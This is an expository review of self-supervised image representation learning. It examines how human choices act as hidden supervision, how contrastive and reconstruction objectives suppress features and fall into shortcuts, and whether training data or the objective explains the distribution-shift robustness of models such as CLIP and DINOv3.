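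Small experiments can give the opposite impression. In *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the original DINO recipe one at a time. Accuracy fell from 24.6% to 16.4% without colour changes and similar alterations. Without random cropping, the model collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.8%. Their alternative, which learns from the change between neighbouring video frames, nearly matched DINO at segmentation but reached only 8.8% on the classification test. Its training videos also involved human direction, because the people who filmed them were performing actions from a list.

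### Which test guides the design

Labels can shape a model without entering its training loss. *DINOv2* modified an earlier method step by step and tracked accuracy on ImageNet with a k-nearest-neighbour test, which gives each picture the label of the labelled pictures most similar to it. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.0%. ImageNet's labels therefore influenced the choice of batch size, patch size and parts of the loss.

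Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) say in *SelfAugment* that this practice is common, but a hospital whose scans have no labels cannot use it. They propose judging an encoder by how accurately a probe predicts which way a picture has been rotated. Across hundreds of sets of alterations and other settings, the results agreed closely with those of labelled tests (a rank correlation above 0.94). A hospital could use this method without labels, although Reed and colleagues needed labelled tests to show that it works.

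Human supervision is explicit in post-training, which uses example answers and preferences. It can also affect results credited to an encoder. Fan and colleagues' encoder learned without language, but to test it on questions about pictures, they connected it to a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through post-training, and then trained the language model further on example questions and answers.

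### Borrowed encoders

Many papers with "unsupervised" in the title start from a model pretrained by others. Lao and several assistants checked all 287 papers with that word in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. The share that relied on an outside pretrained model grew steadily. Much of the pretraining came from a few model families, including DINO, MoCo and CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, so a method built on it can be called unsupervised only if CLIP's own training is left out of account.

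Over the same period, the share of CVPR papers with the word in their titles fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Lao offers several explanations, including that pretraining is now so common that nobody thinks to mention it. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they do show a risk of misplaced credit. If a new method finds the outlines of objects without labels, it may have learned to do this itself, or the DINO encoder inside it may already have had that ability.

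### Objections and a checklist

Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, but takes this as a reason to state them, since hidden assumptions make it hard to tell why a method works or when it will fail. This responds to the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the line between supervised and unsupervised learning is only a matter of words. Lao also accepts that some useful regularities, such as the geometry of a scene or the way objects move, don't come from human preferences.

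The objection still has some merit when applied to the word "supervision". A label gives the model the right answer for an example, while a photographer who centres a tiger only affects which examples exist. Calling both supervision hides a difference in how much work people did and how directly they steered the result. But Lao's argument depends only on whether these choices change what a model learns, and the experiments with selected data show that they do.

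Some argue that developers should exploit photographers' habits wherever these match the task. Lao doesn't object, and asks only that researchers say when they do this. Lao disagrees with those who say only performance counts, because a high score on familiar benchmarks doesn't show whether a method will work on microscope slides, which may have no main object. Lao also argues that more attention to assumptions would let researchers judge methods by what they were designed to do, rather than fragment the field as some fear.

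Lao proposes that papers disclose six things. DINOv3's developers have already published most of the answers for their model.

| What to disclose | Details | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of pretrained models | Which models, and roughly how much computing power | DINOv2 supplied the representations for sorting the images. |
| Frozen or adapted parts | Which layers stay fixed and which change | The encoder stays frozen in the main tests, with trained components on top. |
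| Scope of the pretraining data | Size, type, public or private, overlap with the task | The data combines 1,689 million Instagram images with public datasets. |
| Biases in the data | Sources, filtering rules, typical subjects and viewpoints | Clustering balanced the subjects, and a search added images similar to chosen datasets. |
| What the model learns to ignore | Alterations used and known failures | Large and small crops of an image should match. |
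| Leakage from tests | Whether anyone tuned the model on evaluation data | ImageNet-1k filled a tenth of the training steps and is also a test. |

The list is short enough for authors to use, but it records choices without measuring their effects. A reader would learn that DINOv3 trained on ImageNet-1k, but not how many points this added to its score.

### Credit for robustness

Lao lists robustness among the properties that researchers may credit to a new method when it comes from the pretraining. Researchers could also credit the pretraining method with robustness that comes from how its data was selected. The *DINOv2* comparison included ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers. The model trained on unselected web images scored 59.4%, and the one trained on selected images scored 73.9%. Both models used the same objective, network design and number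 of training steps, and each trained on 142 million images. Selecting the data therefore raised the score by 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, but by only 2.5 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Models trained on equal amounts of data can still differ in robustness because of how people chose the images. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) credits a new model's gains to its objective, partly because the model trained on 161 million images, about a tenth as many as DINOv3. But its developers had chosen those images with a DINOv2 encoder and used ImageNet as one of their guides. The comparison with DINOv2 is fairer because the two training sets are similar in size and the developers selected images the same way, though from a different pool of web images. Researchers can confidently credit robustness to an objective only if they train the competing models on the same images.

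## Why features learned without labels might survive a change of data

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) wanted to test an argument for why training without labels should make models more robust. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, they made the first systematic comparison of how models trained on the same images, with and without labels, perform on changed data.

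### Stopping at the easiest feature

A network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds can rely on the water behind most waterbirds, which is easier to recognise than the shape of a beak. Once the network gets most photographs right from the water alone, training almost stops, before the network has learned about beaks. In ordinary classification training, the correction to the true label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that label. The correction is therefore 50 times smaller when p is 0.99 than when the network is guessing between two birds and p is 0.5.

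Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a classifier of toxic online comments and found that the training signal soon shrank almost to nothing on comments where a shortcut worked. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favors the shortcut in a simple problem where the label depends on whether two features agree.

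Exceptions, such as a duck in a field, still produce large corrections. A network may memorise them, but it can also learn the real rule from them. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models had to predict whether the sum of a list of integers was odd or even, and could take the shortcut of checking only the largest number. Raising the share of examples on which the shortcut worked from 50% to 90% made large enough models more likely to learn the real rule. The proposed explanation is that the models learned the easy examples quickly, so the exceptions drove the rest of training. If the shortcut has no exceptions, the labels cannot correct it.

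Shi and colleagues call supervised training "target-driven" and training without labels "input-driven". A model trained without labels cannot fill in a hidden beak from the water around it, and it cannot match two crops of one photograph by the water alone if many other photographs in the batch also show water. Training therefore keeps rewarding features that would be redundant for predicting the label, and the encoder still represents the beak if the water later disappears.

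### Eight algorithms and a retrained head

Shi and colleagues compared a supervised network with seven methods that use no labels. Three of these, SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (a simplified relative of BYOL), compare altered copies of an image. The other four are autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it.

MNIST-CIFAR, one of the six datasets, joins a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image. In the training data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane. In the shifted data, the pairing is random, so the digit no longer predicts the object.

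The researchers froze each encoder and trained two linear probes, or heads, on it. One head learned from the ordinary training data and the other from shifted data. The gap between them on shifted test images is the head bias:

b = acc(f, c_shifted) − acc(f, c_ordinary)

Here f is the encoder, c is the head, and acc is accuracy on the shifted test images. Subtracting the bias from the retrained head's accuracy gives the accuracy of the ordinary head. These are the averages for recognising the object:

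| Encoder | Retrained head | Head bias | Ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (3 methods) | 86.1% | 34.8 points | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder (4 methods) | 79.9% | 29.3 points | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 0.8 points | 50.7% |

With the ordinary head, every kind of encoder scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. The self-supervised encoders had kept the information about the object, while almost none of it could be recovered from the supervised encoder with a linear head. The ordinary head had been trained on data in which the digit always gave the right answer, so it relied on the digit. Training a head to use the object instead took new labelled examples in which the digit and the object disagreed. Someone who doesn't know that the data has changed, or can't label any of the new data, would gain nothing here from using a self-supervised encoder.

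The same happened with CdSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes. When each of three shapes always had its own colour in training, retrained heads recognised shape 82.7% of the time with self-supervised encoders and 44.0% with the supervised one. Subtracting the head bias leaves both at about 33%, which is chance. Accuracy among the self-supervised methods ranged from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

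However, the advantage appeared only when colour and shape matched perfectly. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.75 or less, retrained heads recognised shape essentially perfectly with either kind of encoder. A modest number of exceptions let the supervised encoder learn shape too. Most real shortcuts have exceptions, so MNIST-CIFAR is close to the best case for the argument.

Shi and colleagues also used two collections of real images. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the task is to find tumours. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and other sites, and its score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. For the last two datasets, they selected images from these collections so that the label matched the hospital or continent perfectly. For example, all the healthy tissue they selected came from two hospitals and all the cancerous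 tissue from a third. The scores below are for retrained heads.

| Dataset | Self-supervised | Autoencoder | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, label matches hospital | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| FMoW | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
| FMoW, label matches continent | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

On the original collections, the self-supervised encoders were slightly ahead of the supervised encoder on one and six points behind on the other. They did better than it when the shortcut was perfect, though by only about a point on FMoW.

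Shi and colleagues also report how far accuracy falls between ordinary and shifted data, using the retrained head for the shifted data. On FMoW, the supervised encoder lost 37.7 points and the self-supervised ones lost 9.1. Adding these losses back gives ordinary accuracies of 73.3% and 38.7%, so the supervised encoder started much higher, and it was still more accurate on the shifted data (35.6% against 29.6%). Unlike effective robustness, this measure doesn't adjust for a model's ordinary accuracy, so a model can show a small drop simply because it was poor to begin with.

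### When an ordinary head would be enough

An encoder would be more useful if a head trained only on the original data kept working on new data. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out when theory can guarantee this. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any input does not. For example, a head might learn from photographs of animals and then have to classify sketches. Ruan and colleagues call photographs and sketches domains, and assume that each domain includes every possible answer.

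Their theorem says that a representation Z of the input X gives the guarantee if and only if it meets two conditions:

R[Y | Z] = R[Y | X]

supp p(Z | d) = supp p(Z) for every domain d

R is the lowest achievable average loss in predicting the label Y across the domains. The first condition therefore means that the representation keeps everything useful for predicting the label. The support, supp, is the set of representations that can occur, so the second condition means that sketches and photographs must produce the same set. If sketches produced representations that no photograph did, training on photographs would not determine what the head predicts from them. An encoder could meet the second condition by giving every image the same representation, but this would violate the first.

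The second condition can fail on MNIST-CIFAR. No training image pairs a car with a 1, so an encoder that records both digit and object maps such an image outside the support of the training representations. Two heads can make the same predictions on every training image but different ones on this image. Keeping more features satisfies the first condition but can make the second harder to meet.

Choosing a representation that meets both conditions requires knowledge of the new domain. Ruan and colleagues prove that, without that knowledge, for any unfamiliar domain on which a learned representation succeeds, there are many possible domains on which it does worse than a constant representation. They also tested this on PACS, a collection of images in four styles. When they left the target style out of the encoder's training, the worst-case log-likelihood, for which zero is perfect, fell from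 −0.8 to −4.2.

Unlabelled images can replace labels from the new domain if the alterations used in training keep the correct label the same but hide which domain an image came from. The usual alterations don't hide the domain, because a recoloured or flipped photograph still doesn't look like a sketch. A caption comes closer, because "a dog with a ball" could describe a photograph or a sketch. Ruan and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why CLIP, which learned from captions, is so robust.

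Their experiments mostly support it. On PACS, which tests the head on a style of image it was not trained on, a CLIP model scored 90.3%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary supervised training. DINO scored 76.1%, even after extra training meant to remove style from its features. But on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, a larger CLIP model scored only 36.9%, compared with 53.0% for supervised training. Ruan and colleagues think CLIP's training data lacked such pictures. DINO had neither captions nor CLIP's range of images, so comparing it with CLIP does not show which of the two mattered.

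The theorem is also stricter than practice requires. It assumes unlimited training data, and its guarantee must hold for even the worst head that fits that data. A linear head has far fewer ways to fit the training data and still fail when the data changes, so a representation that fails the second condition may still work.

### How contrastive learning loses features

The input-driven argument assumes that solving the pretext task requires the features a later user will want. Often a few easy features are enough to solve the task, and the encoder discards the others, an effect researchers call feature suppression.

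In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained SimCLR on images of two handwritten digits. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other, then tested how well a linear probe could recognise the small digit.

| Width of the larger digit | SimCLR, small digit | Supervised, small digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.2% |
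| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5%, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit beside a large one. Lowering the temperature in the loss raised SimCLR's score on the small digit only to 39.9%.

Matching two altered copies of an image within a batch takes little information. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 images, and doubling the batch adds only one bit. Chen and colleagues showed why this is a problem by attaching a random number to each image and keeping it the same in both copies. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning useful features of the image. BYOL, which uses no wrong candidates, had the same problem in a preliminary test. The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which still had to reconstruct the image.

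Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) that, under simplified conditions, an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it keeps or discards a feature, so better optimisation doesn't ensure that the feature is learned. Roughly speaking, the loss is lowest when copies of an image have matching representations and different images are evenly spread out. An encoder could spread images out by colour and ignore shape, or spread them out by shape and ignore colour.

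They then trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the wrong candidates harder to reject improved how well the encoders represented shape and texture, but they represented colour less well. If all the candidates are red, for instance, colour no longer helps to tell them apart, so representing it does not lower the loss.

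Shi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Robinson and colleagues to the head, which only Shi's group retrained on shifted data. That difference can't explain the results of Chen and colleagues, who trained the probe on images with a single digit, so it had no larger digit to rely on. The design of the images may matter more. SimCLR learned both digits when they were the same size, and in MNIST-CIFAR the digit and the photograph are also the same size. Shi and colleagues also altered the two halves separately, so the digit did not stay constant as the random number did.

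In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a retrained head could not recover features that the encoder had failed to represent clearly. They pretrained SimSiam on image collections with known shortcuts, then trained its linear head on balanced data in which the shortcut no longer worked. On Waterbirds, a standard test with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was still only 48.3% for the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The corresponding figure on MetaShift, another test of misleading context, was 42.3%.

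The usual alterations may contribute to this, because a crop can remove the bird and leave the water. To test this, Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered pictures from different groups. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% when the groups had the same kind of background but different kinds of bird, and 11.2% when they had the same kind of bird but different backgrounds. So after alteration, pictures that shared a kind of background were more alike than pictures that shared a kind of bird. Balancing the groups during pretraining did not reliably help. The best of three balancing methods raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.0 points, but all three reduced accuracy on two other datasets.

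Several changes to training reduce the problem. Robinson and colleagues adjusted the representations during training to make the features the encoder already used less helpful, so that it had to find others. Hamidieh and colleagues removed small weights from the encoder's later layers when it processed one of the two copies. This raised worst-group accuracy from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift, but only from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that longer representations also help, because they leave room for more than the easiest features. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) reports that even long representations can lose information, and adds a prediction task that forces the encoder to retain more of the input.

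### What reconstruction keeps

A model trained to rebuild its input may still suppress features, even though it has to account for everything in the picture. Squared pixel error gives most weight to whatever changes the most pixel values, such as a bright sky, and little weight to the outline of a beak, which covers few pixels.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split images into patterns and ranked them by how much of the variation in pixel values they explain. They then trained classifiers on images that kept only some of these patterns. On TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, accuracy was 45% with the top-ranked patterns, which together explained 90% of the variation, and 55% with the bottom-ranked patterns, which explained only 20%.

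An autoencoder learns the less informative patterns first, and its features keep improving for classification long after its reconstructions look good. Even the final reconstruction error is a poor guide to accuracy, which ranged from 50% to almost 90% among models with the same error on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. This may be why the autoencoders did so badly on FMoW, whose satellite images are full of fine detail. On images without backgrounds, however, much the same features were useful for reconstruction and classification.

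Balestriero and LeCun prove that hiding patches of the image can bring the two goals closer together, while adding random noise to the pixels cannot. The benefit depends on the patches' shape, how much of the image they cover and the dataset. Masked autoencoders still have trouble with misleading backgrounds. *Corner Cases* (2025) varied the size and position of objects against such backgrounds. In that test, a masked autoencoder followed a similar pattern to the other models and did worse than all of them in one group of images.

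### Labels as a guide to what is irrelevant

In more recent theory, labels have an advantage that the input-driven argument leaves out. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models whose inputs mix useful features with irrelevant ones, such as fog. With enough examples, a supervised model learns to ignore the fog however its training inputs are altered, because fog does not help predict the label. A self-supervised model has no label to separate useful features from irrelevant ones, so the alterations must vary the irrelevant features enough, and more data cannot make up for alterations that vary them too little.

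When the irrelevant features are large, methods that compare representations need alterations less precisely matched to them than methods that rebuild the input do, and the reverse is true when those features are small. In an experiment on small photographs with heavy fog, adding light fog to the alterations made the classes easier to separate in a self-supervised model's representation. This helps a developer who knows about the fog, but unforeseen shifts are harder to handle.

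Li and colleagues found a way to model the whole input while still using labels. Their generative classifiers learn what inputs look like for each label, then choose the label

ŷ = argmax p(x | y) p(y)

where p(x | y) is the probability of the whole input x given label y, and p(y) is how common the label is. A model of waterbirds has to account for the beak as well as the water. With every model trained from scratch on the same data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. On tumour slides from a new hospital, the figures were 90.8% and 78.3%.

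These classifiers are slow to use because they evaluate the input once for every possible label. They are also not always more accurate. On the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made the real feature a less consistent guide to the label, and the generative method then did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

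They also tested whether modelling the input without the label helps. One network learned to predict the text of each comment and then its label, so it modelled the text without seeing the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% for the same design trained on labels alone, so predicting the text did not prevent the shortcut. Putting the label before the text made the network a generative classifier and raised this accuracy to 61.4%. The test used one dataset and no large-scale pretraining, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from learning on far more text.

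## Whether the objective or the data makes image models robust

CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model from 2021, lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar images than earlier models. Years of research on training methods had achieved little on the same tests. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways: it learned from 400 million web images, used captions instead of labels, and had a contrastive loss much like SimCLR's. If the loss explains CLIP's robustness, self-supervised models with similar losses should be robust whatever images they learned from. If the images explain it, those models should gain little robustness from training on ImageNet.

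### Accuracy above the curve

Effective robustness, a measure from Taori and colleagues, is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test set. The prediction comes from a curve fit to the results of many ordinary ImageNet models.

Suppose an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet. Ordinary models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so the curve predicts about 63% for both. An ordinary model that scores what the curve predicts has an effective robustness of 0. CLIP models lost only about 6 points, so the CLIP model would score about 69% and have an effective robustness of about 6 points. People do about equally well on both datasets, so harder photographs don't explain the drop.

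Shi and colleagues reported the plain drop in accuracy, which has no such correction. If a model scores 76% on the ordinary test and 64% on the shifted one, replacing half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 categories lowers its scores to about 38% and 32%. The drop halves from 12 percentage points to 6, even though the model is worse on both tests.

Most of the evidence on large image models comes from six variants of ImageNet.

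| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repeat of the original collection procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | Real objects against random backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong |
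| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths |

Results on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation. The dataset contains only photographs that one particular network misclassified, so networks of similar ability do badly on it almost by definition, and the curve bends sharply.

### The same images with and without captions

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the training captions, the text prompts used to classify images after training, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same curve.

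Testing the captions required images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team looked up what the photographers had written about them. They recovered titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For example, a photograph labelled "drake" was titled "Reflected Duck" and had tags that included "lake" and "water". The text contained the name of the category for 94% of the images.

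They then trained the same image network twice on these photographs, once with the captions and CLIP's loss, and once with the labels. The caption model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the label model 48.7%, but on most of the shifted tests both models lay close to the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, made the caption model more accurate but no more robust at a given accuracy.

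A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robustness. The team took an encoder trained on these photographs with SimCLR, which uses no text. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, which gave them labels for 11.4% of the photographs, and fine-tuned the encoder on those.

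| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning on labels found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the curve for ImageNet models. But Fang and colleagues found little or no effective robustness in SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet. So a model trained with SimCLR's objective on one set of images had effective robustness, while a model trained with a closely related objective on another set had little or none.

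The prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments, changing the prompt wording, including putting random words around the category name, changed accuracy a lot. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Effective robustness is therefore a poor guide when a change to a model also makes it much less accurate.

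Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images are the main cause of the robustness. Their experiments show convincingly that the choice of images matters, but provide less evidence about which property of the images is responsible, because they compare a few whole collections and don't vary diversity by itself. They also could not determine what SimCLR contributed on YFCC-15M, because a network trained only on the 1.7 million labelled photographs was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

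Even if this account is right, self-supervision can help indirectly. The team argues that captions are useful because they let a model learn from varied images that nobody has labelled consistently. The same argument applies to SimCLR, which could train on the 89% of YFCC-15M that had no usable label.

### A benchmark that seems to favour self-supervision

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *CNS-Bench*. They compared ViT-B/16 networks trained on the same ImageNet images and found that those pretrained with self-supervision and then fine-tuned were more robust than those trained with labels from the start.

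Their test images come from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They trained a small adjustment to the model's weights for each pairing of 100 ImageNet categories with 14 kinds of change. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and graffiti, and six are weather or dirty air. Multiplying the adjustment by a larger number produces a stronger change, such as more snow or a more painterly picture. The adjustment is off during the first quarter of the model's generation steps, so the object mostly keeps its shape. The benchmark has 32,028 images at each of six strengths, from unchanged to severe.

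The main score compares how much a model's errors increase with how much those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, increase:

relative error = Σₛ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σₛ (Aₛ − A₀)

Eₛ is the model's error rate at strength s, Aₛ is AlexNet's, and E₀ and A₀ are their error rates on unchanged images. A score of 0.5 means the model's error rate rose half as much as AlexNet's, so lower is better. The table shows this score, averaged over the 14 changes, and accuracy at the lowest and highest strengths.

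| Model, all of roughly the same size | Pretraining images | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, strongest change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | ImageNet | 87% | 69% | 0.926 |
| DeiT3, trained with labels | ImageNet | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 92% | 78% | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 92% | 79% | 0.669 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million selected images | 91% | 82% | 0.524 |
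| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 87% | 81% | 0.230 |

Fine-tuned DINO, also pretrained on ImageNet, has a relative error of 0.636 in the benchmark's main comparison and 0.676 in its full results. All three self-supervised ImageNet models easily beat the supervised baseline in the first row, which Dünkel and colleagues chose, but none beats DeiT3, a more modern recipe for training the same kind of network with the same labels. Changing the recipe for training with labels affected the score more than switching from labels to self-supervision did.

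The measure also matters, because relative error ignores how well models with the same accuracy on unchanged images usually do on changed ones. Among the models trained on ImageNet with labels, those that scored 92% on unchanged images scored 77% to 81% under the strongest change. The masked autoencoder and MoCo v3 fall inside that range, so they show no clear effective robustness. Fang and colleagues found the same for other self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet. The two results therefore disagree much less than they seem to, and the difference between real and generated images isn't needed to explain them. The accuracies are rounded to whole points, so a difference of one or two points means little.

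The models with broader training data do stand out. CLIP and the older ViT were equally accurate on unchanged images, but CLIP was 12 points more accurate under the strongest change. This fits the explanation based on data. However, the filter used to remove generated pictures that no longer showed the right object was based on CLIP and DINOv2, so it may also have removed some pictures that would have fooled those two models.

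Fine-tuning lowered DINO's relative error from 0.851 with a linear probe to 0.676. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's from 0.230 to 0.482, even though CLIP then made about a third fewer errors on the changed images overall. Andreassen and colleagues had found in 2021 that effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning. A plausible explanation for the difference is that CLIP may lose some of what it learned from images far more varied than ImageNet's, while DINO had learned only from ImageNet.

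Dünkel and colleagues also tested a generative classifier, the type that Li and colleagues found better at avoiding shortcuts. On snow and cartoon images, its accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for the older ViT and 5 for the masked autoencoder. Modelling the whole image evidently doesn't protect a classifier against every kind of shift.

### Changing only the loss

The effect of the objective is easier to isolate when the images and the rest of the recipe stay fixed. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) does this for MoCo v3 on ImageNet. It replaces InfoNCE, which compares each image with its own list of candidates, with a loss that ranks all pairs in a batch together. The shifted score below is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

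| Encoder and test | InfoNCE, ImageNet | InfoNCE, shifted | Ranking loss, ImageNet | Ranking loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, linear probe | 73.2% | 38.2% | 73.5% | 39.7% |
| Small, nearest neighbours | 68.4% | 31.5% | 70.9% | 35.4% |
| Base, linear probe | 76.7% | 42.0% | 75.6% | 42.0% |
| Base, nearest neighbours | 71.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% | 38.1% |

In three of the four comparisons, the loss that did better on ImageNet also did better on the shifted tests. In the fourth, the ranking loss was 1.1 points behind on ImageNet but tied on the shifted tests. With InfoNCE, moving from the small to the base encoder added 3.5 points on ImageNet and 3.8 on the shifted tests, so a model 1.1 points behind on ImageNet should also have been about a point behind on the shifted tests. The ranking loss may therefore add about a point of robustness beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

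Results on ImageNet-C were similar. With a linear probe, the base encoder kept 65.7% of its ordinary accuracy when trained with the ranking loss and 64.7% when trained with InfoNCE. The objective seems to matter a little, but the experiment covers only two losses from one family and includes no supervised model.

### DINOv3 against caption-trained models

Much larger self-supervised models now do as well on the shifted tests as models trained on captions. Siméoni and colleagues froze each encoder in the table below, trained a linear probe on ImageNet's labels and applied it to the shifted tests without further training. Franca is a self-supervised model trained on open datasets, and PEcore is a caption-trained encoder from Meta. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

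| Encoder | Training | ImageNet | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Self-supervised | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca | Self-supervised | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
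| PEcore | Captions | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |

DINOv3 does about as well as the two caption-trained encoders on sketches and renditions and has the lowest error on damaged photographs, so this degree of robustness doesn't require captions. The self-supervised encoders differ much more from one another. DINOv3 is only 1.1 points better than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 10.0 points better on ImageNet-R and 12.6 points better on ObjectNet.

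These comparisons can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. DINOv3 has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, learned from about twelve times as many images, and adds Gram anchoring. Web-DINO is closer to DINOv3 in both size and number of images, yet scores 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R, so those two factors are not enough to explain DINOv3's score. The selection of images, the details of training, and DINOv3's use of ImageNet itself in a tenth of its training steps could also contribute. Seeing ImageNet during pretraining could help on all of these tests, since they share its categories.

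Models trained on labelled images can also be highly robust if they have enough labels. Siméoni and colleagues quote results for a network with 22 billion parameters that Google trained on billions of labelled images. It scored 94.3% on ImageNet-R, 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet, in a slightly different test. With enough data, models from all three kinds of training can exceed 90% on ImageNet-R.

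The shorter test runs that compared selections of images for DINOv3 do hold the method fixed, and they included ObjectNet.

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected Instagram images | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Balanced across subjects | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Similar to chosen datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Choosing images that resembled existing datasets helped mainly on ImageNet, while balancing the subjects helped more on ObjectNet. This is modest evidence that variety itself matters. But ObjectNet scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the selection methods, far less than the gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3, so selection from this pool of images can't account for most of that gap.

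The advantage also holds for object detection. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector on top of the frozen encoder and tested it on COCO-O, which contains images of the COCO detection test's categories under six kinds of shift. The detector scored 66.4, compared with 64.0 for the best competing system, and its effective robustness was 36.8, compared with 34.7. Both effective robustness values are high because the baseline assumes that a detector keeps only about 45% of its ordinary score.

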